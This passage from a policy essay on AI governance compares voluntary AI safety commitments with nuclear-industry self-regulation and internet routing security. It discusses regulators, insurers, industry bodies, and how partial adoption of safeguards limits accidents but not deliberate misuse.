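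AI also lacks an insurer with INPO's influence. Thomas argues that developers will discount the cost of a catastrophe because they could not pay for one anyway. Even in nuclear power, private insurers sell policies of only $500 million, and the federal liability law makes plant operators share costs beyond that.

Some companies also stay out despite the shared risk. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a US government programme for new kinds of reactors, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many such start-ups have never built a reactor, and some doubt that rules designed for large plants suit small ones. They have little to lose yet, but an accident at one of them could still hurt the whole industry. Newer AI companies may likewise see less benefit in protecting the industry's reputation than the leading companies do.

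AI has a regulator in Europe, where the Commission can now examine models and order them off the market. In the United States, California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that three states have taken early steps toward outside audits. But the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

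The White House has an AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, but Stan reports that the pledges it agreed with six companies remain voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. For now, an American auditor who found safety failures at an AI company comparable to those at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant would have no federal regulator with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to shut the operation down.

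AI has no equivalent of INPO either. The Frontier Model Forum exists to identify good practices, support research and help its members share information, but it does not list inspecting or grading members among its core tasks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before release. The idea came from an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA.

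Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory, with a government agency approving the body's rules. This would give AI the regulator that the voluntary version lacks. It would also let rivals agree on safety standards without breaking competition law, a concern oil companies had too.

Even the nuclear arrangement now looks less secure. The NRC plans to reduce its plant inspections, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Participants at a Center on Global Energy Policy roundtable in February 2026 concluded that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. Using INPO's success as a reason to weaken the regulator is risky if that success depended on the backing of a strong regulator.

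### Can one analogy prove anything?

Internet protocols are only one case, and anyone who relies on a single case can choose one that supports the conclusion they want. For example, they could choose civil aviation to defend voluntary commitments or the investment banks to attack them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics reject the analogy because AI has many more uses, is harder to detect and involves more private companies. Hatz found that much of the analogy's value does not depend on close similarity between the two technologies. An analogy can supply concepts, suggest policies that would otherwise seem too radical to discuss, or show why a policy that worked in one field would fail in another.

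The internet comparison can show which mechanisms to look for, though it can't give the probability that an AI company will keep a promise. It is more informative than a single story about one industry because it contains many smaller comparisons, such as between Dutch domains with a discount and .com domains without one, or between federal agencies' domains, which they had to sign, and their routes, which they didn't.

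The mechanisms are more believable if they appear in several very different industries, not only in routing. Registrars improved what registries measured and paid for, and nuclear operators improved when their peers could see their grades. RAND compared seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, to see how governments and industry could protect advanced AI. It also questioned whether self-regulation would be adequate under competitive pressure. These examples could still reflect biased selection.

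### Was partial adoption good enough?

Another objection is that the internet has done well without universal security. People bank and shop online every day, although most domains are unsigned and most networks don't check routes. If patchy voluntary adoption was enough for the internet, it may be enough for AI.

Voluntary adoption was enough partly because other things limited the damage. TLS protected websites even when routing failed, and a few large networks could stop most false routes for everyone else. Failures were also usually reversible, as the YouTube hijack was. An AI developer can likewise switch off a faulty model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and deaths from a biological attack could not be reversed.

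AI developers have also prepared less for failures. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that their policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Preparing would benefit many organizations, but those that did the work would bear the costs, so Mengesha expects too little investment, as in the free-riding account of routing security. Mengesha proposes borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, for instance by agreeing in advance on shared procedures and permanent places to coordinate.

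The benefit of partial adoption depends on the kind of harm. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and good safeguards would cut this to 0.2%. With no safeguards, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. If nine of the ten developers adopt the safeguards, that chance falls to about 4%, so most of the benefit comes before the last company joins.

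Now suppose that the danger is someone who wants help making a weapon, and that all ten models could provide it. If nine developers block such requests, the attacker can use the tenth model, so the nine have protected the public very little unless the tenth is less capable or harder to get. The internet's experience is a fair reason to value incomplete adoption as protection against accidents, but when the danger is deliberate misuse, one capable developer outside the agreement can undo most of the others' work.
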